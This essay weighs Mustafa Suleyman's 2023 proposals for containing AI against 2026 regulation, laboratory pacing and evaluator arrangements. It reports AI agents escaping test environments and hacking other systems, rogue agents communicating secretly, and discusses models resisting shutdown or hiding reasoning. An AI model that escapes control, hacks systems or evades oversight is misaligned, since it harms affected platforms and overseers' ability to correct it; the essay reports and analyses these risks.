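The European Union has come closest to what he asked for. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Harris and Raskin are right that the prize outweighs almost any penalty, the power to restrict market access matters more than the fine. Like a licensing system, the law lets officials examine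 a model and keep it off the market, but developers, unlike aircraft manufacturers, do not need permission in advance.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the case will support Suleyman's remark in the 2023 excerpt that "regulators regulate for things they can anticipate".

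The American government moved faster and with fewer rules. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote on 5 June, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the order provided the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. A week later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

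Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. It looks much like Suleyman's suggestion to Axios that the thinking behind export controls could apply at home, and it kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days. But it is a poor match for aviation, where a manufacturer can read the rules before it designs the aircraft. Conner noted that in mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had already objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion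 and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. States can act quickly, but in this case the speed came from the kind of loosely supervised power that Suleyman wanted to restrain.

The international agreements are weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, where Suleyman now works. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement resembles the treaty Suleyman wanted in that companies signed alongside states, as he and Bremmer had recommended. But it falls short because the two men had also insisted that a single gap could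 ruin any agreement, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is close to Suleyman's aim, but it is still a request, and Guterres had already called for a global AI watchdog in July 2023. The United Nations has made more progress on the scientific body. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, discussed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*, is meant to give countries a shared, evidence-based understanding of the technology, much as Suleyman and Schmidt proposed. The panel can inform negotiations between the United States and China,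 but it has no power to inspect their data centres.

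## What he asked of laboratories, and what they have refused to build

A laboratory can let inspectors into its data centres without a treaty. Companies can start on four of the ten measures in *The Coming Wave* by themselves: safety research, outside audits, development teams that include critics, and legal structures that take more than profit into account. Suleyman had tried several of these at DeepMind before he recommended them, and the most ambitious attempts failed.

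### Safety research, audits and company charters

The book calls for safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that ten times as many people should be working on misalignment. He thought the work had to happen where people build the models, because anyone else would be "playing catchup by a couple of years". He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who suggested that this belief explained why alarmed and unconcerned staff got on so well, since both groups wanted to be at the frontier. The belief is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the newest models, but a weaker reason to found another company, because each founder who acts on it adds a competitor.

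He had supported three outside checks: red teaming by academics, audits of a model's size, and audits of its abilities. But he worried that a doctoral student who learned one laboratory's secrets might soon take a job at another. He preferred penetration testers, consultants whom companies pay to break into their own systems, and had discussed the idea with Jen Easterly, then head of the American government's cybersecurity agency. These consultants would lose business if they leaked secrets, but they could say publicly whether a company met a standard. They might also lose business by reporting that a client had fallen short, a familiar problem in financial auditing, and he offered no solution.

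Suleyman spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to give outsiders a say. The founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. He and his colleagues later spent two years preparing an ethics board for Google itself, with nine independent members. The board could not block a product and could see only what the company chose to show it, yet it still lasted only about a week. Campaigners objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman says three members resigned, then James did, and Google lost interest. Wiblin concluded that sharing power with the wider public means giving influence to people whose views the staff find offensive.

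The collapse also ended a larger plan by Suleyman's group to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". The company would have had a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, and the freedom to spend much of its income on scientific and social aims. Alphabet, Google's parent company, backed out after seeing what had happened to the board. A charter like this needs the consent of the owner, who gives up control under it.

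In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Besides the testing and cybersecurity promises, they agreed to guard against insider theft and to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Suleyman wanted some of the commitments to become law. He thought a legal duty to share weaknesses would be complicated, but hoped companies would make a custom of telling one another about them. The companies would keep the weaknesses confidential for about 60 days before anyone published them.

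### Warning of a race while running in it

The book calls for ways of "buying time, slowing down", while Inflection was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. Several 80,000 Hours listeners had asked whether Suleyman was speeding up the race he wished were not happening, so Wiblin put the question to him.

Suleyman thought the main threat to states was the proliferation of power, and that the mere existence of a larger model was not dangerous. He did not expect a chatbot to escape, deceive people and change its own goals. He also argued that the incentives to build such models were so strong that "me not participating" would not make them less likely. Taking part gave him a seat at the White House and let him push safety up the agenda. He promised that, when the time came, he would step back from autonomy and from recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites and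 retrains itself. Inflection was working on neither. Its chatbot, Pi, did not write code, and other developers could not build products on it.

The point about Pi is fair, since a closed chatbot gives people less power than published weights do. But Suleyman also expected open-source developers to stay only two to three years behind the frontier. If so, a company that advances the frontier also brings closer the date when everyone has the same abilities. Every competitor can also make his point about incentives, which weakens it. He also needed Inflection to be both too small to affect the race and important enough to influence the White House, which is possible but convenient for his argument.

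The training runs were probably less alarming than they sounded. Suleyman said Inflection's models would be 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. He also disclosed how many chips the company had, so that outsiders could work out what it was able to train: 6,000 of Nvidia's H100s, rising to 22,000 by December. Suppose each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum. In 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, the full cluster could perform

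$$22{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, so this would be roughly four times as much. A run ten times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied the cluster for about nine months, and one 100 times the size for about seven years.

He expected the industry as a whole to train models 1,000 times larger within three years. That forecast looks wrong too, at least if "larger" means compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took under $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure is less than five times the estimated compute for GPT-4. Better methods produced much of the progress that Suleyman expected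 from size, which weakens his case for "scale audits". An inspector who measured only compute would have missed most of that progress, so tests of what a model can do now look like the more valuable half of his proposal.

### From Inflection to Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that Suleyman had joined to run Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its other consumer AI products, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), a later repost of a Chinese news report. Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff went with him. Inflection kept its public-benefit charter, but the charter bound the company and did not stop the people who had been building its models from leaving. This seriously limits what legal forms can do for safety in an industry where a few dozen researchers can make up most of a laboratory's value.

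In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that the obsession with superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction" in policy debates. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft superintelligence team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) said the team would build a "humanist" kind, one that is very capable but stays limited, controllable and in people's service. He ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", rejected the idea of a race, and wrote that Microsoft would not build superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits".

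His argument relies heavily on the claim that systems for a single field are easier to contain. His best example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20 per cent for doctors. It shows how useful a specialised medical system could be. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs general-purpose language models through a diagnosis, and its best score came with a model from OpenAI. It therefore depends on the kind of model that people find hard to contain. Another of his examples, a companion that helps everyone learn, act and get things done, is hardly confined to one field.

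His view of the danger has also changed. In 2023 he separated misuse, an immediate problem, from AI acting against human efforts to control it, which he put about a decade away. He cautioned that "10 years" was not a precise figure, as opposed to eight or twelve. Two years later he wrote that every laboratory and government would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" on how to guarantee its safety. In 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) mentions this among a series of incidents in which groups of rogue agents hacked online platforms and communicated secretly with one another. These were failures of control only three years after the interview, though none was the existential threat that Suleyman had placed a decade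 away.

Microsoft responded in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct for its own models, which Suleyman's team develops. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Any breach counts as a failure, a rule meant to deter models from finishing tasks by dangerous means. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that the models may not hide their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is for models from 2027 onwards. These refusals are sensible, but writing them down is easier than getting models to follow them. A model that obeys a rule against resisting shutdown is already aligned in the respect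 that matters most, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to ensure that.

Suleyman thinks the way Anthropic trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. Anthropic has a team that studies whether models might have welfare, and it has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Suleyman holds that suffering needs a biological pain network, so a model can only imitate it. He did not change his mind when an interviewer raised research on internal patterns in models that work somewhat like pain. His worry about control doesn't depend on this view, since a model that considers its feelings before obeying is harder to manage whether or not those feelings are real. Yet Anthropic's published constitution for Claude also generally puts human oversight first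 when aims conflict, so Microsoft and Anthropic are closer in practice than the disagreement suggests.

In December 2026 Suleyman, still chief executive of Microsoft AI, told a Fortune conference that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that he expected models to outperform people at many or most digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest, and thought training runs with 1,000 times today's compute were already on the way. He also said Microsoft stayed two or three months behind the frontier "deliberately", because being at the very front is so expensive. When Wiblin asked him in 2023 about a similar policy at Anthropic, a supposed reluctance to be first to train or release anything, Suleyman flatly denied that Anthropic was holding back from training at scale. His own claim deserves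 the same suspicion, because outsiders could not easily tell whether Microsoft was choosing to stay behind or was unable to catch up. Even if it was choosing to, a rival two months behind still gives the leaders a reason to hurry.

### Saying no

In a Center for Humane Technology episode at the end of 2025, Aza Raskin paraphrased Suleyman as saying that, with AI, what people refuse will define progress more than what they accept. The blurb for the 2023 interview makes a similar point about getting good at saying no, but the wording is the Center's. The closest line in Suleyman's own writing is in the 2025 essay, where he says that if a technology fails to advance human civilisation, "we should reject it".

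Tristan Harris had just given two examples of weapons that people know how to make but have chosen not to build. A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing that the explosion would turn into long-lasting radioactive fallout. Blinding lasers destroy an enemy's eyesight, and countries agreed to ban them in 1995. Harris also wanted nobody to build superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agreed that people could control it.

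The cobalt bomb is a poor precedent. It has no customers, and an army that used one could not occupy the ground it had poisoned, so countries lost very little by refusing it. The laser ban is a better precedent, because lasers are a profitable general-purpose technology used in surgery, manufacturing and communications. Countries gave up one cruel application and kept the rest, which is the kind of selective refusal Suleyman has in mind. A ban on AI that coaches people in making biological weapons would fit this pattern well, since almost no legitimate business depends on it.

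Autonomy is harder to give up, because although it is dangerous, an AI agent is worth more to its buyer the longer it can work without supervision. Inflection did without it in 2023, and other companies built agents anyway. Self-improvement is harder still to give up, because a laboratory that uses its models to develop better ones gains an advantage over every laboratory that doesn't. A company that refuses to build either capability mostly puts itself at a disadvantage, unless its competitors refuse too.

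### The laboratories' limits in late 2026

In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, the heads of the leading laboratories began to talk openly about slowing down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman hinted at an agreement between companies. Suleyman told Herrera that it was time for coordination, which he defined as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", a much smaller step than slowing down. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a pact. Executives had previously suggested that competitors would need the government's consent to slow down together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated.

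Anthropic then acted alone. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, as did work at the other laboratories.

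Two other parts of the announcement are closer to what Suleyman asked for in 2023. Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which directly concerns proliferation, the threat he considered most serious. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The wait is short, and Amodei called it an experiment, but it does restrict something close to self-improvement, from which Anthropic profits.

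On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which is about as clear a conditional refusal as any laboratory has made. A limit needs a unit, though, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $n$ tokens is

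$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so the model can become much better at programming or hacking without predicting text any better. The objection is strong, because a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous, and the limit would encourage it to do so. Several tests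 of dangerous abilities would be harder to game than a single number, though competitors would find them harder to agree on.

Laboratories have gone further in giving outsiders access than in adopting any of the proposed limits. In September Suleyman said that putting evaluators inside laboratories still required finding a neutral third party, deciding how the arrangement would work, setting a date and settling details with regulators. A month later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) an arrangement in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently,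 although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can do far more than the Google ethics board could, since they can look for themselves and tell the public what they find. Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner represents a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only report its findings and is there at the company's invitation.
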